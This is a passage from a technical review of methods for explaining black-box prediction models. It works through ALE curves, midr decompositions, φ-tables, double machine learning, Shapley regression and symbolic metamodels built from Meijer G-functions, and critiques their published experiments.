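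Accumulated local effects, or ALE, avoid both problems by averaging changes in the prediction instead of its level. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, calculates them as follows:

1. Divide the range of the input into intervals, with about the same number of rows in each.
2. For each row, obtain two predictions, one with the input at the top of its interval and one with it at the bottom, keeping the row's other inputs.
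3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

The rows move only a short distance, so they stay close to real cases. Each row is compared with itself, so whatever its other inputs add to the prediction cancels out. In the worked function, moving x2 across an interval of width 0.1 changes every prediction by 0.1, whatever x1 is, so the ALE curve is a straight line with slope 1 even if the correlation is 0.95.

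Apley tested this on 200 cases in which two inputs were nearly equal and the outcome was x1 + x2². No case had a low x1 and a high x2, and a decision tree fitted to the data made predictions for that combination that were much too high. This pushed up the partial dependence curve for low values of x1, while the ALE curves stayed close to the truth. Apley then added noise to the outcome and trained a neural network on each of 50 fresh datasets. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed, yet many of their partial dependence curves were useless. Both kinds of model were accurate wherever there were data, and the errors arose because partial dependence also used their predictions for combinations of inputs that the data didn't contain.

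ALE also takes less computation than partial dependence. It needs two predictions per row for each input, while partial dependence needs one per row for every value on the plot. With 50 values, partial dependence needs 25 times as many predictions.

ALE curves are harder to interpret when the inputs interact. In the model x1 × x2, with standard normal inputs and a correlation of 0.9, the partial dependence of x1 is 0 everywhere, but its ALE curve is 0.9(x1² − 1), which is U-shaped. For any single case, the prediction follows a straight line as x1 changes, so the U doesn't describe any individual case. It arises because x2 is mostly positive in cases with a high x1 and mostly negative in cases with a low x1. Apley considers the choice between the two curves largely academic, because nobody should interpret either input's curve alone when the interaction is strong.

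### Splitting the model into functions of one and two inputs

Separate curves don't show how much of the model they leave out. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, an R package, fit a surrogate made up of all the curves together:

f(x) ≈ constant + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fjk(xj, xk)

The surrogate has one curve for each input and one surface for each pair of inputs. The package fits them by minimising the squared difference from the model's predictions, and centres each surface so that the surface contains only what the pair adds beyond the two separate curves. Asashiba and colleagues call the share of the model's variance that the surrogate misses the uninterpreted variation ratio, which equals 1 minus the fidelity. For the worked function, the decomposition is exact, so the ratio is 0. The curve for the first input is 2(x1² − 1), the curve for the second is x2, and the surface for the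 pair is zero.

Their demonstration uses simulated data with ten inputs, five of which have no effect. One pair of inputs interacts, and another input has a U-shaped effect. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 cases and decomposed it into a surrogate made of 10 curves and 45 surfaces. The surrogate left 0.12% of the variance in the network's predictions unexplained on the training cases and 0.53% on 2,000 new ones. Both errors are very low, but the second is higher because a flexible surrogate can overfit a model's predictions, just as a model can overfit outcomes, so the error on new cases is the one to report.

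Asashiba and colleagues also repeated Apley's experiment with two nearly equal inputs. Their curves agreed closely with ALE in all 50 trials, while partial dependence diverged from the true function. The main drawback is size. With the settings they used for timing, 16 inputs require 3,400 fitted values, and 50 inputs would require almost 32,000. Nobody can read all the resulting surfaces, so in practice a reader would look at the largest few and check how much the rest add to fidelity.

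| Method | What the user gets | When to prefer it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward marginal effect | The change in one prediction for a chosen step | For a question about a particular case and a realistic change | A long step can leave the data |
| Partial dependence | The average prediction with one input set to the same value in every row | When inputs are nearly independent, or the user wants to probe unusual combinations | Averages over cases that may never occur |
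| ALE | A curve built from small changes to real cases | When inputs are correlated | With interactions, no single case need follow the curve |
| midr | A curve for each input, a surface for each pair, and the fidelity of the whole | When interactions matter and the user wants an account of the whole model | Grows with the square of the number of inputs |

None of these methods produces a formula. The user gets plots, or long lists of values from which to draw them.

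### The φ-table

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, go back to the format of a regression table. Their method fits a straight-line surrogate to a black-box model's outputs:

1. Calculate SHAP attributions for a sample of cases, average their absolute values, and keep the k inputs with the highest averages.
2. Record the model's output for every case, and standardise the outputs and the selected inputs by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.
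3. Fit an ordinary linear regression of the outputs on the selected inputs.
4. Report each input's SHAP importance, coefficient, standard error, confidence interval and p-value, together with the surrogate's fidelity.
5. Resample the cases with replacement many times (a bootstrap), refit the regression each time, and report how much the coefficients move.

The standard errors use the robust HC3 formula, which allows the gaps between surrogate and model to vary in size from case to case. These gaps come entirely from curves, interactions and omitted inputs that the straight line misses. In ordinary regression, such gaps represent noise in the outcomes, but a trained model normally gives the same output every time for the same input.

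For the bootstrap, Kim and colleagues divide the size of the change in the whole set of coefficients by the size of the original set and call the result D. The stability score is the average of 1 ÷ (1 + D). It equals 1 if the coefficients never change, and 0.5 if the change is always as large as the original set.

One of their examples explains a random forest that predicts median house values in Californian districts. The surrogate has a fidelity of 0.765.

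| Input | SHAP importance | Coefficient | 95% interval | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 | 0.990 |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 | 0.149 |
| Latitude | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 | 0.980 |
| Longitude | 0.099 | −0.574 | −0.606 to −0.541 | 0.979 |
| House age | 0.081 | 0.146 | 0.133 to 0.158 | 0.968 |

If two districts differ by one standard deviation in median income but match on the other four inputs, the surrogate's predicted house values differ by 0.78 standard deviations. Predicted values fall towards the north and the east, both of which lead inland because California's coast slants. Average occupancy ranks second, but its interval includes zero and its coefficient is very unstable, which the ranking alone would not show.

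A second example, about the heating needs of buildings, shows that a coefficient can have a narrow interval and still be hard to interpret. The table gives surface area a coefficient of −0.270, with the building's compactness held fixed. But compactness relates volume to surface area, so an architect could hardly change surface area without also changing compactness.

### Why an important input can have a coefficient of zero

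Kim and colleagues prove that importance and direction can come apart, using a family of functions that includes the worked function:

f(x1, x2) = a(x1² − E[x1²]) + c × x2

The inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and x1 is equally likely to be positive or negative. The SHAP attributions are then the two terms of the function, so x1's importance grows with a and exceeds x2's once a is large enough. Because the inputs are independent and standardised, the coefficient of each in the best-fitting linear surrogate is the average of the input times the output. For x1 this is

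E[x1 × f] = a × E[x1³] − a × E[x1²] × E[x1] + c × E[x1 × x2] = 0

Each term is zero because positive and negative values of x1 cancel out. For x2 the same calculation gives c.

The worked function has a = 2 and c = 1. With 1,000 cases, its φ-table would look approximately like this:

| Input | SHAP importance | Coefficient in original units | Standardised coefficient | 95% interval (standardised) |
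|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.94 | 0 | 0 | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| x2 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 to 0.39 |

The standardised coefficient of x2 is 0.33 because the outputs have a standard deviation of 3. x1 has a large effect, but in opposite directions on the two sides of zero. Someone used to regression tables would wrongly conclude that it has little or no effect. For x1 = 2 and x2 = −1, the model returns 5 and the surrogate returns −1.

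The fidelity is 1/9, or 0.11, because the surrogate reproduces only x2's share of the variance. Readers can tell from this low value that most of the model's behaviour is missing from the table, and the high SHAP importance of x1 suggests that the missing part involves x1. A partial dependence or ALE plot of x1 would show its U-shaped effect.

Collecting more data doesn't help. With 100,000 cases the interval for x1 would shrink to about −0.013 to 0.013, and the table would show the same misleading zero with ten times the precision. The interval measures how well the analyst knows the slope of the best straight line, whether or not a straight line fits the data.

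A coefficient of zero can be misleading even when fidelity is high. If the function were 2(x1² − 1) + 10x2, the fidelity would be 0.93 and the coefficient of x1 would still be 0, but raising x1 from 2 to 3 would add 10 to the prediction. A reader who cares about a particular input also needs to see its curve.

High fidelity does not guarantee stable coefficients. Kim and colleagues consider a model that returns x1 + x2. A linear surrogate has a fidelity of 1, but if the inputs have correlation ρ, sampling errors in opposite directions for the two inputs grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − ρ) in the coefficients. At a correlation of 0.95, the factor is 20.

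### How the φ-table performed

In the first of four experiments, Kim and colleagues built a function whose inputs had known roles. Two had linear effects, one had a symmetric curved effect, and two worked only in combination. The others were a correlated stand-in, a redundant mixture and pure noise. Over 100 repetitions, the surrogate always gave the two linear inputs the right sign. About 56% of the inputs that SHAP selected had no clear direction, and the rank correlation between importance and coefficient size was only 0.46. The surrogate assigned a strong direction to about 7% of the inputs that had none, though this rate varied a lot between repetitions.

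The other experiments used random forests and seven public datasets. To test the confidence intervals, Kim and colleagues replaced the real outcomes with ones generated from a known formula. They checked how often an interval contained the coefficient that the same forest and inputs would give on the full sample. The intervals contained this coefficient 97% to 100% of the time for six datasets, but only 75% of the time for the Californian housing data, where a quarter of the signs were also wrong. The test was fairly easy to pass, because the full sample presumably included the cases they used to calculate the intervals.

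With the real outcomes, the results depended heavily on the dataset. For a power plant's output, every selected input had a clear direction and the fidelity was 0.98. For bicycle rentals, 36% of the selected inputs had no clear direction and the fidelity was 0.40. The final experiment compared fidelity with bootstrap stability:

| Dataset | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 0.98 | 0.99 |
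| Californian housing | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Airfoil noise | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.40 | 0.89 |

The surrogate for the housing data fits better than the one for airfoil noise, but its coefficients are much less reliable. Reporting only the fit or only the reliability of the coefficients would hide this kind of difference.

### What the standard errors do not cover

The standard errors in a φ-table estimate only how the coefficients would vary with a different sample of cases if the selected inputs and the trained model stayed the same. They measure much less than the standard errors in the table of children's test scores, although the two look alike.

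They therefore don't account for the selection step, as Kim and colleagues say of their own intervals and p-values. Another sample might put different inputs in the top k, which would change what the remaining coefficients mean. Suppose again that x1 and x2 in the worked function have a correlation of 0.95. If the table includes both, the coefficient of x1 is 0 and that of x2 is 1. If it includes only the top-ranked input, x1, its coefficient is 0.95 in the original units, because x1 now stands in for x2.

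They also exclude the variation from retraining. A model trained on a fresh sample of the same population would give different outputs and so a different table. An analyst can measure this variation by repeating the whole procedure (training, selection and regression) on resampled training data, but this takes a lot of computation for a large model.

Because the surrogate never uses real outcomes, its standard errors don't measure the model's accuracy. An analyst could make every standard error tiny by inventing a million cases and having the model label them, without collecting any new data on houses or patients.

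Retraining a model can change which inputs it uses. In *Machine Learning: An Applied Econometric Approach* (2017), Mullainathan and Spiess predicted house values from the American Housing Survey with the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They divided the data into ten parts and fitted a separate model to each. The ten models predicted about equally well but used different variables, and few variables appeared in all of them. When inputs are correlated, one can replace another with little loss of accuracy. The lasso's coefficients can be read directly, so the differences weren't caused by a black box. A table extracted from any one of the ten models could have perfect fidelity to that model and still be a poor guide to which features of a house affect its value.

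### One coefficient about the world

Someone who wants to know about the world usually cares about one input, such as a vaccine or a training programme. Double machine learning estimates a coefficient for that input and uses black-box models only to remove the influence of everything else. Chernozhukov and colleagues set it out in *Double/debiased machine learning for treatment and structural parameters* (2018). In the basic version, the outcome Y depends on the input of interest D and the other recorded inputs X in this way:

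Y = θD + g(X) + noise

The coefficient θ is the target, and g can be any function. The procedure is:

1. Divide the data into several parts and set one aside.
2. On the remaining parts, train one model to predict Y from X, and a second model to predict D from X.
3. In the part set aside, subtract the predictions from the actual values of Y and D. The remainders, Y′ and D′, are what X couldn't predict.
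4. Repeat this until every part has had its turn, then regress Y′ on D′.

The estimate is the slope of that last regression:

θ = Σ D′Y′ ÷ Σ D′²

For example, D could be vaccination and Y flu, with frailty influencing both. The second model predicts who gets vaccinated, so D′ is the part of vaccination that age, illness and the other recorded inputs don't explain. If X captures frailty well, neither remainder contains frailty's effect.

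The second model also protects the estimate from errors in the first. Flexible models smooth and shrink their predictions, which introduces error, and if an analyst subtracted only an estimate of g(X) from Y, that error would directly bias the estimate of θ. With both subtractions, the models' errors affect the estimate only as products. If each model is off by about 0.1 in standardised units, the bias is of the order of 0.01. Predicting only cases that the models haven't trained on keeps overfitting out of the remainders. Under these conditions, the estimate of θ has a valid standard error that refers to the population, as in the regression of children's scores.

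The method provides one number and explains neither model, so it can't help someone who has to audit a particular lender's model. θ can be read as a causal effect only if X includes every important common cause of D and Y, which the data can't confirm. The basic version also assumes that D has a constant effect. If real outcomes followed the worked function and D were x1, the estimate of θ would be 0, for the same reason as in the φ-table.

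### Testing inputs through the trained model

A few methods try to draw conclusions about real outcomes from the trained model itself. Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Computationally Efficient Feature Significance and Importance for Machine Learning Models*, test whether an input has predictive value. The usual test retrains the model without the input and checks whether the accuracy falls. They simulated an outcome that depended equally on two inputs with a correlation of 0.85. Dropping either input made little difference because the other replaced it, and each one was insignificant under the usual test about half the time.

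Their own test needs no retraining. It holds all the inputs at their averages, lets one of them take its real values, and checks whether this reduces the error in more than half of the unseen cases. The test found both inputs in every simulation, but it can miss inputs that have an effect only in combination. In a model that returns 1 + x1x2 + 2x3, holding x2 at its average of 0 removes the effect of x1, so the analyst has to test pairs as well.

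Joseph (2019), in *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*, proposes a fuller substitute for a regression table, called Shapley regression. The analyst trains a model on one part of the data, calculates Shapley values for the cases in another part, and then regresses the real outcomes on them:

y = β0 + β1φ1(x) + … + βMφM(x) + noise

The regression uses the Shapley values in place of the original inputs, so it can be linear even if the model isn't. If a model has learned the function in the worked example perfectly, φ1 is 2(x1² − 1) and φ2 is x2, and both coefficients are 1. If the model had learned the right curve for x1 but at half its true height, β1 would be 2. If φ1 were unrelated to the outcomes, β1 would be close to 0. So Shapley regression can detect x1, which the linear surrogate misses.

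The test depends on how well the model has learned. Joseph assumes that the model approaches the true function as the data grow, and recommends using more of the data for training than for testing to compensate for slow learning. The training and test data then swap roles over several rounds, and the median coefficient becomes the estimate, with an adjusted confidence level. In Joseph's trials on randomised experiments, model types differed substantially in how well they learned the effects, and one could seldom predict from theory alone which would do best.

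*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) describes a similar regression of outcomes on Shapley values and cautions that the result is conditional on the trained model. It says that accounting for the model's own uncertainty is a harder task that differs by model type. Joseph's rotation accounts for some of that uncertainty because every round trains a new model.

A coefficient in a Shapley regression isn't a slope. It would be 1 for a rising line, a falling line or a U, provided the model has learned the shape well, so the direction has to come from a plot of the Shapley values against the input. Joseph accepts that ordinary coefficients no longer work for reporting such results and offers other summary statistics instead.

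Zhou and Li (2024), in *Leveraging Black-Box Models to Assess Feature Importance in Unconditional Distribution*, recover a direction for a whole population. They combine a trained model's slopes with the distribution of its errors to estimate how a small increase in an input for everyone would move each quantile of the outcome, such as the income below which the poorest fifth fall. Their method assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same after the change. If outcomes followed the function in the worked example, a small increase in x2 would move every quantile up by the same amount. A small increase in x1 would move none of them, because at every level of the outcome the cases that rise balance the cases that fall.

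## Fitting a symbolic metamodel with Meijer G-functions

A formula could show everything that the curves and coefficient tables do, and a reader could also use it to calculate any prediction. To get one, Alaa and van der Schaar fit a very flexible family of mathematical functions to the black-box model's predictions, then convert the result into a familiar expression. They first rescale every input to run from 0 to 1. The remaining steps are:

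1. Draw points at random, uniformly over all combinations of input values, and query the model at each point.
2. Write the metamodel g as a sum of functions of one variable.
3. Represent each of these functions by a Meijer G-function, whose shape depends on a few adjustable numbers.
4. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent, which changes them in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the average squared gap between g and the model.
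5. Convert each fitted function into a familiar expression or, if that fails, replace it with a polynomial.

Uniform draws give every combination of inputs the same weight, whether or not it occurs in practice. If an analyst rescales the inputs of the worked function from a range of −3 to 3, a third of the points have an x1 more than two standard deviations from its mean, where fewer than 5% of real cases lie. Like unrestricted shuffling, the draws also ignore correlations and create impossible cases, so the method fits the metamodel partly to those cases.

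### What a Meijer G-function is

The definition uses the Gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. For a positive whole number k, Γ(k) is (k − 1)!, and at 0, −1, −2 and so on Γ is infinite. A Meijer G-function is the integral

G(x) = (1 ÷ 2πi) ∫ x^s × [Π Γ(bj − s) × Π Γ(1 − aj + s)] ÷ [Π Γ(1 − bj + s) × Π Γ(aj − s)] ds

taken along a path through the complex numbers. The a's and b's are the adjustable numbers. Four whole numbers, m, n, p and q, determine how many a's and b's there are and which of them go above or below the division sign. The analyst chooses these four in advance.

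In practice one can often evaluate the integral by adding up a contribution from each point where a Gamma function in the numerator is infinite. The simplest useful case has a single b, no a's, and only Γ(b − s) in the numerator. This is infinite at s = b, b + 1, b + 2 and so on, and the point b + k contributes (−1)^k × x^(b+k) ÷ k!. The sum is

x^b × (1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6 + …) = x^b × exp(−x)

With b = 0 this is exp(−x), which falls steadily. With b = 1 it is x × exp(−x), which starts at 0 and rises before it falls. Other settings give powers of x, log(1 + x), the cosine, the arctangent and the Bessel functions, a family of wave-like functions that physicists use.

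Most symbolic regression programs choose from a list of building blocks supplied by the analyst, which either includes an exponential or doesn't. With a G-function, gradient descent can move smoothly from one form to another by adjusting the parameters a and b. Alaa and van der Schaar use other G-functions to approximate the slope with respect to each parameter, so the computer can calculate every step.

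### Converting the fit into a familiar expression

The user decides which kinds of expression to allow. Alaa and van der Schaar list four classes, each containing the one before it: polynomial, algebraic, closed-form and analytic. They suggest algebraic expressions for medicine and analytic expressions for physics, where readers know Bessel functions.

After the fit, the algorithm checks whether each one-variable function belongs to the chosen class. If one doesn't, the algorithm tries small random changes to the a's and b's to find nearby values that give an allowed expression. If it finds none, it substitutes a Chebyshev polynomial, a standard way of approximating a curve by powers of x. Polynomials belong to all four classes, so this always produces an answer, but a reader can't tell from the polynomial if the original curve was an exponential.

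The right form is hard to recover because many parameter settings fit almost equally well. *Supplementary Material for Learning outside the Black-Box* (Crabbe, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows this for exp(−x), where the error hardly changes as the parameter b moves slightly away from 0. For example, x^0.01 × exp(−x) has a fidelity of about 0.995 to exp(−x) between 0 and 1. That expression is still readable, but with more a and b parameters, most settings near the best one may have no familiar form.

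### Which equations the metamodel can contain

Writing g with functions of one variable relies on a theorem that Kolmogorov published in 1957. It states that any continuous function of d inputs can take the form

g(x) = Σi outer_i( Σj inner_ij(xj) )

Each inner function takes one input, and each outer function takes a sum of inner functions. With 2d + 1 outer functions, an exact match always exists, but its functions may be far too jagged to write as a short formula.

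Alaa and van der Schaar's software uses a simpler form. It leaves out the outer functions and adds a function of the product of each pair of inputs:

g(x) = Σ gi(xi) + Σ gij(xi × xj)

Crabbe, Zame and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning outside the Black-Box* that for ten inputs this gives 55 terms, of which 10 are functions of single inputs and 45 are functions of products. For 20 inputs it gives 210. Neither equation meets Lipton's condition for simulatability, because a reader couldn't step through it in reasonable time.

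The worked function fits this form exactly. If u1 and u2 are the inputs rescaled from their original range of −3 to 3, the function becomes 72u1² − 72u1 + 6u2 + 13, with no product term. The reader has to convert the coefficients back to the original units. The coefficient 6 on u2 is the change in the prediction over the input's whole range of six units, or 1 per original unit.

The function x1² × x2 is just as short, but it doesn't fit. To see why, suppose that it equals g1(x1) + g2(x2) + g12(x1 × x2), and swap the values of the two inputs. The product stays the same, so g12 cancels out of the difference:

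g(a, b) − g(b, a) = h(a) − h(b), where h(v) = g1(v) − g2(v)

Swapping the values 1 and 0 between x1 and x2 leaves x1² × x2 at 0, so h(1) = h(0). Swapping 0.5 and 0 also leaves it at 0, so h(0.5) = h(0). Therefore h(1) = h(0.5), and swapping 1 and 0.5 should also change nothing. But x1² × x2 is 0.5 when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, and 0.25 when the values are swapped.

The same argument rules out x1x2(1 − x2 exp(−x1)), the equation Alaa and van der Schaar use to introduce their method. This hypothetical formula for heart-disease risk from age and blood pressure gives 0.41 for inputs of 1 and 0.5, and 0.20 when the inputs are swapped. They show how to build it from six G-functions, but their construction needs the outer functions that the software leaves out.

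A metamodel of the wrong form can still score well. Over uniformly drawn points, the following expression has a fidelity of 0.988 to x1² × x2:

x1x2 + x1²/2 − x1/2 − x2/6 + 1/12

When x1 is 0, the true output is 0 whatever x2 is, but this expression falls as x2 rises. Someone who trusted the equation because of its fidelity would report a negative effect that the model doesn't have.

### Importance and interactions from the equation

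Alaa and van der Schaar argue that a metamodel makes separate explanation methods unnecessary, because the user can derive importance scores and interactions from the equation. They use a Taylor expansion, which approximates g near a chosen case x0 by its slopes and the rates at which the slopes change:

g(x) ≈ g(x0) + Σi gi × (xi − x0i) + ½ Σi Σj gij × (xi − x0i) × (xj − x0j)

Here gi is the slope of g with respect to input i at x0, and gij is the rate at which that slope changes as input j rises. In this case, gi serves as the importance of input i. When i and j are different inputs, gij measures their interaction. The derivative of a G-function with respect to x is another G-function, so software can calculate gi and gij exactly.

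For the worked function at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the slopes are 4 and 1. The slope for x1 increases by 4 per unit of x1 and doesn't depend on x2, so the interaction is 0. The expansion is

4(x1 − 1) + x2 + 2(x1 − 1)²

which is exact here because the function contains no power higher than a square. For x1² × x2, the interaction would be 2x1, so the effect of each input depends on the other, and more strongly at higher x1.

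Alaa and van der Schaar describe LIME as this expansion stopped after the slope terms, and SHAP as computing the terms that each involve only one input. The description of SHAP is only loosely true, because a SHAP attribution also depends on the average prediction over the data and can be 0 where the slope is steep.

Ranking features by slope can also understate a feature's importance. At x1 = 0 the slope for x1 is 0, so x2 ranks first, although x1 matters far more overall. In this case the second-order term, 2x1², shows the curvature in x1 that the slope does not capture.

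To test the rankings, Alaa and van der Schaar used three artificial datasets, each with ten inputs, only some of which affected the outcome. They trained a small neural network on each dataset, fitted a metamodel to the network, and ranked the inputs by slope for each of 1,000 cases. The metamodel's rankings were competitive with those of L2X, a method designed to select the important inputs for each case. Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili (2023) repeated the tests in *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions*. SHAP did better than every metamodel on one of the three datasets, in which the relevant inputs change from case to case.

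### Tests on known functions

Alaa and van der Schaar also tested whether the method can recover a known expression. They fitted metamodels to four functions of one variable and compared them with the expressions found by gplearn, a symbolic regression program. The table shows the R² of each result against the true function.

| True function | Metamodel, polynomials only | Metamodel, closed-form expressions | Symbolic regression |
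|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−3x) | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.970 |
| x ÷ (x + 1)² | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.981 |
| sin(x) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| A Bessel function | −4.75 | 0.999 | near 0 |

The closed-form metamodel of the first function was x^0.000004 × exp(−2.99x), which is approximately exp(−3x). For the sine, the method returned a power of x, which fits because sin(x) is close to x over this range. So in one of the four cases, the metamodel had an R² of 0.999 but a different form from the true function.

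The polynomials' R² of −4.75 reflects a failure of the fitting procedure as well as of the class. A constant is a polynomial, and the best constant has an R² of 0, so a procedure that found the best polynomial would score at least 0.

The comparison with symbolic regression favours G-functions because exponentials and Bessel functions are among their simplest special cases, while the expressions gplearn returned contained only sums, products and quotients. Letting gplearn use exponentials might have closed the gap on the first function. All four functions have a single input, so these tests don't show whether the method can learn how inputs combine.

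Abroshan and colleagues tested it on functions of two inputs, and the results were poor:

| True function | 2019 metamodel | Symbolic regression |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−3x1 + x2) | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| sin(x1 × x2) | −2.04 | 0.99 |
| x1x2 ÷ (x1² + x2) | −5.46 | 0.26 |
| sinc(x1² + x2) | −0.26 | 0.89 |

(The sinc function is sin(x) ÷ x.) The second result is the most informative because the 2019 form can contain sin(x1 × x2) exactly, as a function of the product of two inputs, yet the fit was much worse than a constant. The cause must be the optimisation or its settings, not the range of equations the form can express. Abroshan and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and might not have found its best settings, but an analyst who applies the method to a new model also has to find good settings.

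### The breast-cancer model

The main practical example in Alaa and van der Schaar's paper models the risk of dying from breast cancer within five years, using data on 2,000 patients from the UK cancer registry. The black-box model is XGBoost, a boosted-tree ensemble. According to the text, its five inputs are age, number of lymph nodes involved, tumour size, tumour grade and oestrogen-receptor status, which indicates whether the tumour responds to oestrogen.

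XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.833, compared with 0.762 for PREDICT, a risk equation that doctors already use (each ± 0.02). AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. The difference is a good reason to express XGBoost's predictions as an equation, the form that clinical guidelines call for.

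They then fitted one metamodel to XGBoost and another to PREDICT, and ranked the inputs by each metamodel's slopes. They concluded from the differences between the rankings that PREDICT overweights some inputs and underweights others, and that this indicates why XGBoost is more accurate. They also report that the metamodel revealed interactions between receptor status, the number of nodes and tumour size.

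The main text doesn't print the equation or report its AUC or its fidelity to XGBoost. The 0.833 is the black-box model's AUC, not the accuracy a doctor would get from the equation. One reviewer of Alaa and van der Schaar's submission wrote that the metamodel in this example was fairly simple, with a moderate loss of predictive accuracy. The most important number for a hospital is how much of the 0.071 advantage over PREDICT the equation keeps, and the published text doesn't give it. The chart of rankings also includes HER2 status (another tumour marker) and whether screening detected the cancer, neither of which is among the five listed inputs.

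The reviewers liked the idea of learning an expression by gradient descent, but had several objections. One doubted that combinations of Bessel functions would help most practitioners, and wanted a systematic way to trade simplicity against accuracy. The same reviewer asked why the method shouldn't be fitted to the original data instead of to a black-box model. Another asked how it copes with many inputs, how much the result varies from run to run, and whether it can produce only sums. Two reviewers raised their scores after the authors replied, though the first still had some doubts about whether the functions are interpretable.

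### An application to COVID-19

A later medical application did report the accuracy of the equations. In *Global and Local Interpretation of black-box Machine Learning models*, Jana, Minacapelli and colleagues (2021) predicted which COVID-19 patients would die, enter intensive care or need mechanical ventilation. They had 392 patients with 20 inputs each, mostly blood tests. They trained three models on 70% of the patients, and the table gives the AUC on the other 118.

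| Black-box model | AUC of the model | AUC of its metamodel |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.829 | 0.790 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.833 | 0.763 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.820 | 0.752 |

Every metamodel was less accurate than the model it approximated, by 0.04 to 0.07. Jana and colleagues attribute this loss to the small dataset and the large space of G-functions. The individual figures are imprecise because only 36 of the 118 patients had a severe outcome, but a loss of 0.07 in the breast-cancer example would have cancelled XGBoost's advantage over PREDICT.

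The equations are also hard to use. The paper prints only the beginning and end of each exponent, with terms such as 0.2293 × X0³ × X1³, and refers readers to a code repository for the rest. The method fits 210 one-variable functions for 20 inputs, so the equation would have 630 coefficients if each function became a cubic polynomial.

To simplify this, Jana and colleagues ranked the inputs by the coefficients of their single-input terms. In the random forest's metamodel, bilirubin ranked first with a coefficient of 0.009, but the largest interaction coefficient was 3.81. A ranking that leaves out terms hundreds of times larger can easily mislead. This ranking left acute kidney injury out of the top five, although SHAP had placed it first for all three models.

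They concluded that the metamodels had found two important factors, bilirubin and D-dimer (a marker of blood clotting), that the black-box models, SHAP and LIME had all missed. Medical research supports both factors, but a metamodel is supposed to describe the black-box model. If the black-box model makes little use of bilirubin, a metamodel that ranks it first is wrong about the model. Jana and colleagues treat the finding as a reason to trust the black-box models more, but it could equally be a sign that the metamodels have low fidelity, and they don't report fidelity.

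### Symbolic Pursuit

Crabbe and colleagues, who included van der Schaar, designed a second method to produce shorter equations. Symbolic Pursuit builds the metamodel one term at a time, and each term is a G-function of a weighted sum of all the inputs:

g(x) = w1 × G1(v1 · x) + w2 × G2(v2 · x) + …

Here v1 · x means the first input times its weight, plus the second input times its weight, and so on. The procedure is:

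1. Create query points by mixing random pairs of training cases. The mixing proportions are mostly close to 0 or 1, so most points lie near a real case.
2. Query the black-box model at these points.
3. Find the weights and the G-function that best match the predictions.
4. Subtract this term from the predictions, and fit the next term to what is left.
5. Refit the earlier terms after adding each new one.
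6. Stop when another term would bring too little improvement.

Before applying each G-function, the software scales the weighted sum to stay below 1 and replaces negative values with 0.

Fitting the terms separately lets the algorithm try several choices of m, n, p and q for each. Crabbe and colleagues prove that five choices cover most familiar functions, including exponentials, sines, logarithms and Bessel functions. To save time, they used only three of the five in their experiments. The 2019 method fits all its terms at once, so with ten inputs it would have to compare 5^55 combinations.

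Abroshan and colleagues object that this form can't represent even x1 × x2. That is true of a single term, but three are enough:

x1x2 = ½(x1 + x2)² − ½x1² − ½x2²

Four cubes of weighted sums similarly give x1² × x2, which the 2019 software can't express. But a reader shown the four cubes might not recognise this simple product.

Crabbe and colleagues tested the method on five public datasets, dividing each at random five times. They trained a neural network and a support vector machine, which predicts from a case's similarity to selected training cases. The table compares each model's R² on real outcomes with the metamodel's fidelity to that model, both on unseen cases.

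| Dataset | Network, R² on outcomes | Fidelity to network | Support vector machine, R² on outcomes | Fidelity to support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.179 | 0.964 | 0.331 | 0.904 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.426 | 0.978 | 0.555 | 0.973 |
| Boston house prices | 0.681 | 0.952 | 0.740 | 0.984 |
| Building energy | 0.926 | 0.988 | 0.928 | 0.985 |
| Concrete strength | 0.538 | 0.988 | 0.676 | 0.971 |

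The metamodels match the models closely and are short. Of the 50 equations, 15 have a single term and 48 have at most three. They also predict the real outcomes almost as well as the models do.

But some of the black-box models predicted poorly. Crabbe and colleagues left all the software's settings at their defaults, and the network for wine explained only 18% of the variance in quality. Such a weak network may have learned little more than a simple trend, which a metamodel can easily copy. The metamodel for wine usually needed only one term, and if that term's G-function is nearly straight, the metamodel is nearly a linear regression.

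The results table doesn't include a linear surrogate, so readers can't tell how much the G-functions contributed. This matters because in the φ-table experiments, a plain linear surrogate had a fidelity of 0.98 to the random forest that predicted power-plant output.

Crabbe and colleagues caution that their method may not suit models with jumps, such as decision trees and random forests, because its equations are continuous. The breast-cancer and COVID-19 models all consisted of trees, so the metamodels in those studies were smooth approximations of step functions.

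### Reading the wine equation

As an example, Crabbe and colleagues interpreted a two-term equation for the wine network. Neither of its G-functions appeared to have a familiar form, so the equation could not be read directly. They took a Taylor expansion around one wine instead. The supplement gives the slopes for all 11 inputs, including these:

| Input | Slope |
|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0.313 |
| Sulphates | 0.204 |
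| pH | 0.186 |
| Total sulphur dioxide | −0.095 |
| Free sulphur dioxide | 0.072 |
| Density | 0.047 |

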